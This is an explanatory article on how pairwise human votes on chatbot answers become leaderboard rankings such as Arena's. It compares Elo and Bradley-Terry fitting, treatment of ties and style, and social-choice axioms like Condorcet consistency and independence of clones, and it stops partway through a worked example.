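# Social choice axioms for ranking AI models from pairwise human preference comparisons

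## How votes between pairs of answers become a ranking of AI models

Public leaderboards rank the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and combine millions of these choices into a single ranking. Developers use the same kind of choices to train AI models. They first fit a reward model, which scores answers, to the choices, and then train the AI model to produce answers that score well.

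Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It is a branch of economics and mathematics that developed around elections and committees. Much of it consists of defining conditions that a voting method should meet and proving which combinations of them no method can satisfy. A leaderboard based on votes is a voting method, so these proofs also apply to it, though not always in the same way as to an election.

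The largest such leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its basic design still follows the paper that introduced it, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Anyone can take part, the models are anonymous, and the platform picks each pair of models at random.

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose someone opens Arena's Battle Mode and asks for a cover letter in plainer English. Two answers appear side by side with no names on them. The user may send follow-up requests to the same two models before choosing. Once the user votes, the names appear and Arena draws two new models for the next request, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Say the names turn out to be Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 4.7, and the user preferred the Gemini answer. In the table of results,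 Argon now has one more win against Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 has one more loss against Argon. That is all a vote is: one person's judgment of which of two answers, from two unnamed AI models, is better. (Some formats also allow a tie.)

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the user cast it before seeing the models' names, so that a company's reputation cannot sway the choice. Arena excludes votes from its Side by Side mode, where users pick the two models themselves.

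In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these battles tended to prefer the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena now estimates the size of both biases while fitting the scores and removes them, so the published scores are not based on a raw count of wins.

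Arena uses Bradley-Terry, a statistical method that gives each model one score, so that the difference between two scores determines the odds that one model beats the other. Arena looks for the set of scores that best matches all the votes at once, so the vote on the cover letter affects more than the scores of the two models compared. If Argon gains a little, every model that has beaten Argon also looks a little stronger. A new public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it.

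### Margins, winners and cycles

This example uses three invented models, A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair. Each row shows how many votes one model won against each of the others.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 |
| B | 49 | – | 90 |
| C | 49 | 10 | – |

One model's margin over another is the share of their head-to-head votes it wins minus the share it loses. A's margin over B is 51% minus 49%, or 2 percentage points, and B's margin over C is 80 points. A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model in head-to-head majority votes. Here, A is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both B and C.

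A rule is any procedure that turns votes into a ranking, a winner or a set of winners. One rule orders the models by average win rate, which is a model's share of wins against each opponent, averaged over all opponents with equal weight. On these votes it puts B first with 69.5%, then A with 51% and C with 29.5%, although a majority of the people who compared A and B directly preferred A. B ranks first because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does. Whether that margin should help B against A depends on what the ranking is for, so the votes alone can't determine which of the two should rank first.

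An axiom is a condition that a rule should meet whatever the votes are. A mild axiom is that if a single vote switches from B to A, A must not drop in the ranking. A more contentious axiom is that any Condorcet winner must come first. Average win rate meets the mild axiom but violates the contentious one in the table above.

The second axiom is conditional because a Condorcet winner may not exist. If two of the 100 people who compared A with C changed their minds, so that C won by 51 to 49, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A. This pattern is called a cycle, and it leaves no Condorcet winner. It also means that each of the six possible rankings places at least one model above a model that beats it. Cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B, then two of the three prefer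 A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### How close the top is

Arena's latest table for text conversations, dated 22 November 2026, covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The last column below converts each model's gap to the leader into the share of votes the leader should win against it, using the usual scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

| Place | Entry | Developer | Score | Leader's expected win rate |
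|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 | 53.4% |
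| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 | 53.7% |

First-place Carbon is seven points ahead of second-place Argon, so about 51% of people who compare the two should prefer Carbon. The models in seventh to tenth place are within two points of each other. With a two-point gap, about 50.3% of people should prefer the higher-ranked model.

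Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena's tables, gives error margins for the same week. Carbon scores 1,527 ± 10 on 4,262 votes and Argon 1,520 ± 5 on 27,193, so their ranges overlap from 1,517 to 1,525. Even with 84,188 votes, Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of ± 3 points, which is more than the gap between seventh and tenth place. The digest lists Fable 5.2 seventh and Opus 4.6 eighth, while Arena's own table has them in the opposite order. Scores at the top are also close when Arena ranks models on software questions alone, with the first two 1 point apart on 3.1 million votes.

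The scores are still useful for comparing models that are far apart. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, has a score of 1,305, and Carbon should win about 78% of votes against it. No plausible quirk in the method will reverse that. But an effect worth five points, from any source, could reshuffle most of the places from fifth to tenth, where developers compete.

### What depends on the order

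Arena, then called LMArena, told users in an introduction that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". Arena has an interest in that being true, but the claim is plausible because Arena tests models before release and passes some of the feedback to their developers, as its *How It Works* describes. Votes can therefore shape a model before it is released to the public under its real name.

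Arena earns money partly from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of its votes, under the name AI Evaluations. Sales ran at an annual rate of $30 million that December, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, which lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers and businesses that Arena works with. The annual rate had passed $100 million by 29 June 2026, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this is not recurring income, because customers pay for what they use. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Earning money from these companies doesn't show that any score is wrong, but it is a reason to want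 a ranking rule that outsiders can check. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its votes.

### How this differs from an election

In June 2026, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, compared the platform with a democracy. "Voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people", he wrote in *$100M in eight months*, which reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. The comparison only partly fits, because social choice theory usually starts from voters who each rank all the candidates, and Arena doesn't collect such rankings.

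With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs. Each person sees only a handful of them, so nobody ranks all the models, and a user who votes a hundred times counts a hundred times. The 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair, but they are spread unevenly. Many pairs of models have probably never faced each other, because Arena retires old models from battles. Telling a true 51% win rate from an even split on direct votes alone takes roughly 9,600 votes on that one pair. Carbon had fewer than half that many against all its opponents combined, so the order at the top depends heavily on indirect evidence from how Carbon and Argon each did against other models.

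The platform also decides which models to pair. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes giving all public models a roughly equal chance of being chosen, with extra battles for new and leading ones. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Arena reweights the votes when it fits the scores and states that the scores stay unbiased whatever the chances are. Reweighting corrects for how often two models are paired, but it can't correct for which models are listed. If a model does unusually well against one type of opponent, its score depends on how many opponents of that type Arena has listed.

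A company can have several models on the leaderboard. Anthropic holds six of the first ten places, Google three and Meta one. Some entries are very similar, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which each appear twice in the top fifteen, once at a high reasoning setting and once without it. A political party that runs two similar candidates usually splits its own vote. A leaderboard of paired comparisons has no single vote to split, and it isn't obvious whether a second similar entry helps the company, hurts it or has no effect. Developers may also test several variants under anonymous labels before they release one, which critics say favours a few large companies.

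Finally, new models keep joining the ranking. Arena added 13 entries to the text table in September 2026 alone. In the first week of that month, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points, 2 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to IT之家's weekly *AI大模型周榜*. By mid-November, IT之家 had Gemini 4 Carbon first on its debut, with 1,526. A week later three more models arrived, and Meta's Muse Wonder slipped from third to fourth with its score unchanged. A better newcomer should push others down a place, but it would be a problem if it also changed the order of the models already there.

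The first question to test is whether the other models keep their order when a developer adds a new one, especially one that voters can barely tell from a model already on the list. The second is whether real votes contain cycles, and what a leaderboard should show if no order agrees with all the majorities. The third is how much a developer can gain just by choosing which models to enter.

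## Fitting scores with Elo or Bradley-Terry

Leaderboards built on paired votes mostly get their scores from Elo or Bradley-Terry. Both methods assume that the gap between two models' scores fixes the chance that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a model with score $R_A$ beats a model with score $R_B$ with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Elo adjusts the scores after each vote, whereas Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once. People often call Arena's scores Elo ratings because the scale is the same, but Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*.

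### One vote at a time

Elo comes from chess. After each vote the winner takes points from the loser:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The step size $K$ sets how far one vote can move a score. An upset moves the scores much more than an expected win does.

Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, $K$ is 32, and each wins one vote against the other. A wins the first vote with an expected score of 0.5, so it gains 16 points and leads by 1516 to 1484. B wins the second with an expected score of 0.454, so it gains 32 × 0.546, or about 17.5 points. B finishes on 1501.5 and A on 1498.5. The two models have identical records, but B leads by about 3 points because its win came later.

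The problem gets worse with more votes. For two evenly matched models at $K = 32$, each new vote shrinks the effect of all earlier ones by about 9%, so a vote loses half its influence after seven more. The gap between the two scores then reflects little more than the last few dozen votes, and it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points, however many votes come in. For comparison, the first ten entries in Arena's text table span 26 points. Lowering $K$ to 4 reduces the standard deviation to about 26 points.

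Giving recent games more weight is useful in chess, because players improve and decline. A released AI model mostly stays the same, so there is no good reason for today's vote to count more than last month's. Elo also violates the axiom that the result must not depend on which voter cast which vote, one of the mildest in social choice theory. If the first and last voters swap their votes, the scores can change.

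*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the order of votes affects Elo scores. It simulated 1,000 votes between two models, then repeatedly shuffled them and recomputed the scores. When one model won at least 60% of the votes, the order hardly mattered. Near 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large $K$. The paper recommends averaging scores over at least 100 shuffles. Human votes on 400 prompts showed the same pattern. Scores were stable for two Flan-T5 models with a 64–36 split, but volatile for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split until they were averaged.

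Averaging does not help if $K$ is too small. In another of their simulations, A beat B in 51% of votes, B beat C in 75%, and A never met C. With $K = 1$, the average over 100 orders still put B 20 points above A, because the scores had too little time to settle. With $K = 16$, A came out 7 points ahead. In the first case, the scores failed to recover the order built into the simulation. Boubdir and colleagues call this a failure of transitivity, a slightly odd name since any list of scores is transitive. The best $K$ depends on how close the models are, which is not known before ranking them.

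*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found that Elo could stay unstable even after 1,000 shuffles, and advised against using it to rank AI models. The paper also measured how often each method kept the order of three models when the first beat the second and the second beat the third. On 244,978 Arena votes covering 57 models, Bradley-Terry kept 77% of these orders and Elo kept 68%.

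*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) still reports Elo, but adds Bradley-Terry because the latter does not depend on the order of updates. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024), Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the fact that an Elo-style score never converges as both its benefit and its drawback, because it can follow a changing population but never settles on a fixed answer.

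### All votes at once

Bradley-Terry gives each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes $i$ won against $j$, the probability of seeing exactly these votes, called the likelihood, is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\, p_{ji}^{\,w_{ji}}$$

The fitted scores are the ones that make $L$ as large as possible. The order of the votes doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so it can't affect the result. There is no step size to choose either. (An Elo update is in fact a small step uphill on the logarithm of this likelihood, using only the latest vote.)

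Only the gaps between scores matter, so a leaderboard can add any constant to all of them. The gap between two models in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5, or a gap of about 70 points. A 55% win rate gives a gap of about 35 points, and 75% gives about 191.

Finite scores don't always exist. If a new model has won all its votes, raising its score always improves the fit, so its best score is infinite. The same happens to a group of models that has never lost to a model outside it. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group contains a model that has beaten one in the other. A chain of comparisons linking all the models is not enough, because the wins must run in both directions. Software usually adds a small penalty for extreme scores, which makes the solution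 finite and unique. Arena also keeps votes involving retired models in its fit, which helps connect models that never met.

### Why the order follows the average win rate

Taking the logarithm of $L$ and differentiating with respect to $\theta_i$ gives

$$\sum_j \left(w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\right)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. At the maximum this is zero for every model, so

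$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of votes model $i$ actually won, and the right side is the number it should have won according to the fitted scores. Bradley-Terry therefore gets every model's total right. It need not get any particular pair right, as the invented models from the previous section show. With 100 votes on each pair, the fit looks like this:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
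|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 51% | 37% |
| A beats C | 51% | 65% |
| B beats C | 90% | 76% |

A won 102 votes in total, and the fitted shares also add up to 102. The fit puts B first, 93 points above A.

This is the order that average win rate gives, and the match is no accident. Suppose every pair has the same number of votes, $n$. Add to both sides of the equation the $n/2$ votes that a model would expect to win against a copy of itself. The right side becomes $n$ times

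$$F(\theta_i) = \sum_{\text{all } j} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}$$

$F$ is the same function for every model and rises with $\theta_i$, so a model with more wins has a higher score. Since all models have the same number of votes, more wins also means a higher average win rate.

The Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter places below it, also gives the same order. If every voter ranked all the models, a model's Borda count would be its average win rate multiplied by the number of voters and the number of rivals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) pointed out this connection for reward models. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) made it exact for fits that penalize extreme scores. In these fits, a model's observed average win rate equals its fitted average win rate plus a small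 multiple of its score. This sum rises with the score, so the order is unchanged.

A leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry to votes spread evenly across pairs of models ranks them almost as a Borda count would. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as the Borda count, including that it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

### Uneven pairing and Arena's weights

The argument holds only if every pair gets the same number of votes. If 4,000 people compared A with B instead of 100, and all the percentages from the example stayed the same, A would have 2,040 wins against B and 51 against C, or 2,091 in all. B would have 1,960 and 90, or 2,050. The fit has to match these totals, so it puts A about 3.5 points *ahead* of B. Preferences and average win rates are the same as before, and only how often the platform showed each pair has changed.

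Uneven pairing changes the order here because no set of scores reproduces every head-to-head percentage exactly. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore has errors, and they are smaller on the pairs with more votes. If an exact fit existed, uneven pairing would affect only the precision of the result.

Since July 2025, Arena has used an improved version of its correction for uneven pairing, which weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that kind of battle appears. In the example, a vote between A and B would get one fortieth of the weight of any other vote, and the fit would again put B first, with a 93-point lead. Arena's claim that its scores stay unbiased however it samples the pairs is best read as meaning that they estimate the scores even pairing would have produced. This is a choice to favour average win rate. It makes the ranking depend less on the platform's scheduling, but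 it does not show that B is better than A.

With these weights, a pair with 20 votes counts as much as a pair with 2,000, so luck in rare pairings matters more, and Arena reported wider confidence intervals as a result. Weighting can't make up for pairs with no votes, so Arena's order can still differ from the one that a complete set of comparisons would give.

### Few votes per pair, and how sure the scores are

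The main practical argument for Bradley-Terry is that it needs little data. If a new model's 1,000 votes are spread across Arena's whole text table, it has fewer than three per opponent on average, which is too few to determine the winner of each pair. But if the opponents' scores are already well known and the contests are close, 1,000 votes are enough to estimate the new model's score to within about 22 points either way, at 95% confidence.

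A score's margin of error is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. This rule gives ±4.1 for Gemini 4 Argon, with 27,193 votes, and ±2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188. The published margins are slightly wider, at ±5 and ±3, and Arena's weights would widen them.

Arena used to compute its intervals by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the votes, refitting the scores on each and measuring the spread. In July 2025 it moved to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. The intervals can vary in width between models. In a sample run of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, while an earlier preview of it scores 1,098 with an interval from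 1,082 to 1,114.

Arena uses these intervals to give each model a "rank spread", which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the sample run, the Gemini preview's spread is second to sixth.

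The rank spread is rather cautious for comparing just two models. The preview's interval overlaps slightly with that of a ChatGPT-4o version 20 points below it, so their rank spreads overlap and Arena would call them tied. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference. The caution is reasonable for someone scanning hundreds of models, since a few large gaps will turn up by chance.

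The intervals account only for sampling error in the votes, not for the possibility that one score per model is the wrong way to describe the preferences. With a million votes on each pair in the A, B and C example, the interval around B's 93-point lead would become very narrow, but a majority would still prefer A to B.

Bradley-Terry also predicts the result for pairs that never met. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Daynauth and colleagues tested predictions by hiding a quarter of the votes and comparing each model's expected wins with its actual wins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Elo scored 0.90 on the Arena data and Bradley-Terry scored 0.82. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each score, scored 0.88. On a smaller dataset with nearly equal numbers of votes per model, the three methods scored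 almost the same. They concluded that Bradley-Terry overrates strong models when votes are spread unevenly across models, and recommended Glicko for large, uneven datasets.

That explanation is hard to square with the algebra above. Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for win probabilities, and Bradley-Terry picks the scores that fit the training votes best. With about 184,000 training votes and only 57 scores there is little room for overfitting. An ordinary fit also can't overstate a model's total wins in the training data, because the totals must match. The gap probably comes from how the study measured accuracy, or from how it handled ties or weights. (The test also says little about pairs that never met, because a random quarter of the votes will mostly fall on pairs that also appear in the other three quarters.)

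The related worry about newcomers is sounder, since a new model can look too strong after a lucky start. Glicko addresses this by tracking how uncertain each score is, while Arena relies on a minimum number of votes and on its intervals. NVIDIA's *Arena*, an unrelated tool for comparing model outputs, uses a later version of Glicko.

### What to do with ties

Plain Bradley-Terry does not model ties. The method Arena published in 2024 counts each tie as half a win for both models. This is simple, but it narrows the gaps between scores. Suppose A wins 60 votes against B, loses 20 and ties 20. Dropping the ties gives A odds of 3 to 1 and a lead of 191 points. Splitting them gives A a record of 70 to 30 and a lead of 147 points.

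Arena collects some votes by turning one-model chats into battles. These votes always favor one answer, so a given difference in quality may look slightly larger in them than in battles that allow ties. How much this matters depends on how common ties are.

There is a good argument for splitting ties, and it comes from an example that its authors used for another purpose. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied the randomness in how models choose their words. In their example, three models each answer two prompts, and each prompt has one good and one bad answer. The models give the good answer with these probabilities:

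| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% |

If a rule counts only outright wins, the ranking can depend on whether the models share random numbers, which has nothing to do with the quality of their answers. When the models answer independently, model 3 comes first and model 1 last. When they share the same random numbers, so that no model gets luckier draws than another, there are more ties and model 1 comes first. Sharing random numbers doesn't change the difference between wins and losses on each pair, so counting ties as half wins gives the same order both ways, with model 1 first, then model 3, then model 2.

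Splitting ties does throw away information, though, because 100 ties look the same as 50 wins and 50 losses. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, instead gave ties their own probability. They started from two older models. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter declares a tie when the perceived gap between two answers falls below some threshold. With $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$ and a tie parameter $\nu \geq 1$, the probabilities are

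$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\pi_i\pi_j(\nu^2 - 1)}{(\pi_i + \nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

With $\nu = 1.5$, two equal models tie 20% of the time. If one leads by 200 points, they tie about 15% of the time. The Davidson model also makes ties more likely between models with similar scores, but it sets the probability of a tie in proportion to $\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$.

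Both models use a single tie parameter for all pairs, and on Arena's data their errors for ties exceeded 10%. Ameli and colleagues let the parameter vary by pair. Fitting a separate parameter for every pair would risk overfitting, so they calculated each one by adding contributions from the two AI models being compared. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, and predictions of wins and losses improved by a similar amount. The improvement makes sense if some AI models produce answers that are hard to tell apart from any other model's, while others divide voters sharply. The added parameters matter less to someone who only wants a ranking, because they mainly improve the predicted frequency of each outcome.

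### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and lists. Bradley-Terry can take this into account with one more term:

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \beta\,(z_i - z_j)$$

Here $z$ measures a feature of each answer, such as its length, and the fit estimates the scores together with $\beta$, the feature's effect on votes. If A beats B 60% of the time, it would normally lead by 70 points. If A's answers are also longer, and the extra length accounts for 50 of those points, the adjusted lead is 20. LMArena uses such terms for its style-controlled leaderboards, and Arena cites the ease of adding them as one reason it chose Bradley-Terry. The corrections for answer position and for models from the same company work the same way.

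Once the fit includes style, the ranking by score may no longer match the ranking by average win rate, even if every pair has the same number of votes. Each model's expected wins still match its observed wins, but $\beta$ now accounts for part of them. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Whether scores should be adjusted for length depends on why longer answers win. If voters are impressed by length itself, the adjustment removes a distortion and keeps developers from benefiting from padding. But some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needed, and then the adjustment penalises a model for being useful. The votes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena made plain Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard while it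 studied how style affects votes there.

### Models that succeed and fail together

Bradley-Terry treats a 50-point gap the same way whether the two models come from rival companies or are two versions of the same model. One score per model can fit closely related models badly, so Ameli and colleagues also built a version that allows for correlation. Each model's performance on a request is an average quality $\mu_i$ plus a random part, and the random parts of two models can move together. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ becomes

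$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_i - \mu_j)/\sqrt{s_{ij}}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the variance of the difference between the two random parts. If two models do well and badly on the same requests, $s_{ij}$ is small, and a slight difference in average quality decides more of the votes. With a gap of 0.2, the better model wins 55% of the time when $s_{ij}$ is 1, and 60% when it is 0.25.

For 427 models, there would be 91,378 variances and covariances, about as many as there are pairs of models. Ameli and colleagues therefore assume that a few shared factors produce the correlations. Different sets of covariances can also imply exactly the same votes, so one can't read the individual values as facts about the models. The variances of the differences between models don't have this problem, and the researchers use them to measure how similar two models are and to group models into tiers.

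This version still orders all the models by a single score, $\mu$. The model with the higher $\mu$ always has a better than even chance of winning, whatever the value of $s_{ij}$. Correlation can change the size of a majority but can't produce a cycle, so this version, like plain Bradley-Terry, can't reproduce cycles that appear in real votes.

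## Choosing the conditions a ranking should meet

Bradley-Terry can rank a model above one that beats it in direct votes. Whoever picks the ranking rule has to decide whether that is a fault, and which other results would be faults. Adopting an axiom settles one of these questions in advance.

### Five users and a copy

Suppose five users compare models A and B, and three of them prefer B. Bradley-Terry then puts B about 70 points ahead. A's developer now submits A-copy, a slightly worse version of A. Two users rank A first, A-copy second and B third. The other three rank B first, then A, then A-copy. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Each user compares every pair once:

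| | against A | against B | against A-copy | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| A-copy | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Bradley-Terry has to match the totals, so it now puts A first, about 53 points above B. The fit predicts that A wins 58% of its votes against B, but A won 40%. B still beats each of its rivals 3 to 2. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) used the same five preferences, with colours in place of models, to criticise the usual way of training models on human votes.

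The copy helps A because everyone can tell it is worse than A. If users couldn't tell the two apart and split their votes evenly, A and A-copy would have 4.5 wins each, and B would stay first with 6.

### Majority winners, clones and irrelevant alternatives

Condorcet consistency requires that any Condorcet winner comes first. Bradley-Terry violates this axiom in the example because B is a Condorcet winner but is not ranked first. On a leaderboard, this failure could put a model in first place even though it loses its direct contest with the model in second. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) show in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* that Elo can fail in the same way.

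The example also breaks independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) states the axiom for two clones in two parts. Removing one clone must not change whether any other candidate wins, and the remaining clone must win exactly when at least one of the two won before. No user places B between A and A-copy, yet adding the copy moves first place from B to A.

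That version covers only winners. For whole rankings, *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) also requires that clones stay together in the final order and that merging them into one entry not change the rest of the order. A leaderboard would fail this version if adding a minor update of one model reversed the order of two unrelated models ranked 40th and 41st.

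Arena's users don't submit rankings, so nobody can check whether two models are adjacent in every user's ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives two sets of users who rank six models differently but produce exactly the same pairwise votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable substitute, calling two models clones if they have the same margin against every third model. Real near-duplicates will rarely match exactly, and independence of clones guarantees nothing for them. Delemazure proved that with four or more candidates, under every clone-independent rule studied, removing one of two near-clones can change the winner even if only a tiny share of voters rank another candidate between them. In three sets of real votes, though, this happened less often the closer the two candidates were to being clones.

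Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is far more demanding, because the third model can be anything. The order of two entries must depend only on votes between those two. Keep all three entries from the example and let A's two supporters move A-copy from second place to last. No vote between A and B changes. But B now beats the copy 5 to 0 and has 8 wins in total, so it overtakes A, which still has 7. (A-copy now has no wins, so its Bradley-Terry score is finite only with the usual penalty on extreme scores.)

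Arrow's axiom compares two sets of votes on the same list of models, but a leaderboard's list keeps changing. Arrow blurred this difference by motivating the axiom with a candidate who dies after the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a long dispute over whether he had confused two conditions. Average win rate fails both conditions for the same reason, which is that each model's score includes its results against every other model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that rankings by mean win rate can change when other models join or leave, while the majority result between two models stays the same.

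### Luce's axiom is about voters

Luce's choice axiom is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the same name as Arrow's axiom. Under Luce's axiom, the odds that someone picks one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. It concerns how people choose, whereas Arrow's axiom concerns how a rule counts their choices. Bradley-Terry assumes that voters follow Luce's axiom, but as a ranking rule it violates Arrow's.

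If votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, then with enough votes, a model's score would not depend on which other models were included, so adding a copy would do no harm. The model with the highest score would also be the Condorcet winner. Adding the copy causes a problem in the five-user example because A beats its copy 5 to 0 while both do equally well against B, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce both results.

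Real votes depart from the formula in the same direction, though by less. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, comparing direct votes between two models with the result implied by their votes against shared opponents. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the indirect results implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, votes were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict if the score gap were 37% larger than the indirect results implied. The equivalent gap was 26% larger between sizes of one generation and 12% larger between other models from the same company. A likely reason is the correlation between related models that Ameli and colleagues allowed for.

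The figure for versions falls from 37% to 19% if each tie counts as half a win for both sides. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Arena's votes also can't test Luce's axiom itself, because users see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues had language models choose among three. Over all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which violates the axiom. For a given prompt, though, the effect was clear in only two of the four model judges.

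### Unanimity, monotonicity, merged groups and strategic votes

Unanimity requires that if every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y. Average win rate meets this axiom when everyone ranks every model, because a voter who prefers X to Y also prefers X to every model they place below Y. On a leaderboard, different people judge different pairs, so X could win all 20 of its votes against Y and still rank lower because other users voted against X in comparisons with other models. This isn't clearly a fault, though it would look odd, because the 20 people who compared X with Y are only part of the population.

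Monotonicity requires that switching a vote to a model never lowers its place. Bradley-Terry meets it even when some pairs of models are compared more often than others, since the switched vote raises the model's score relative to every other model's. A leaderboard that ran elimination rounds could fail it, so a developer could gain when its model loses votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which six voters rank A, B, C, five rank C, A, B, four rank B, C, A, and two rank B, A, C. C has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and A beats B 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B drops out instead, and A loses to C 9 to 8.

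The axiom for merged groups, also called consistency or reinforcement, covers results that two separate groups of voters share. If at least one model comes first in both groups, then the combined winners must be exactly the models that come first in both. The Borda count meets this axiom because points from the two groups simply add up. Bradley-Terry meets it too if every pair has the same number of votes within each group. With uneven pairing it can fail, as in this invented case where A and B have both met C but not each other:

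| | A's wins against C | B's wins against C |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Everyone else | 60 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Combined | 69 of 110 | 85 of 110 |

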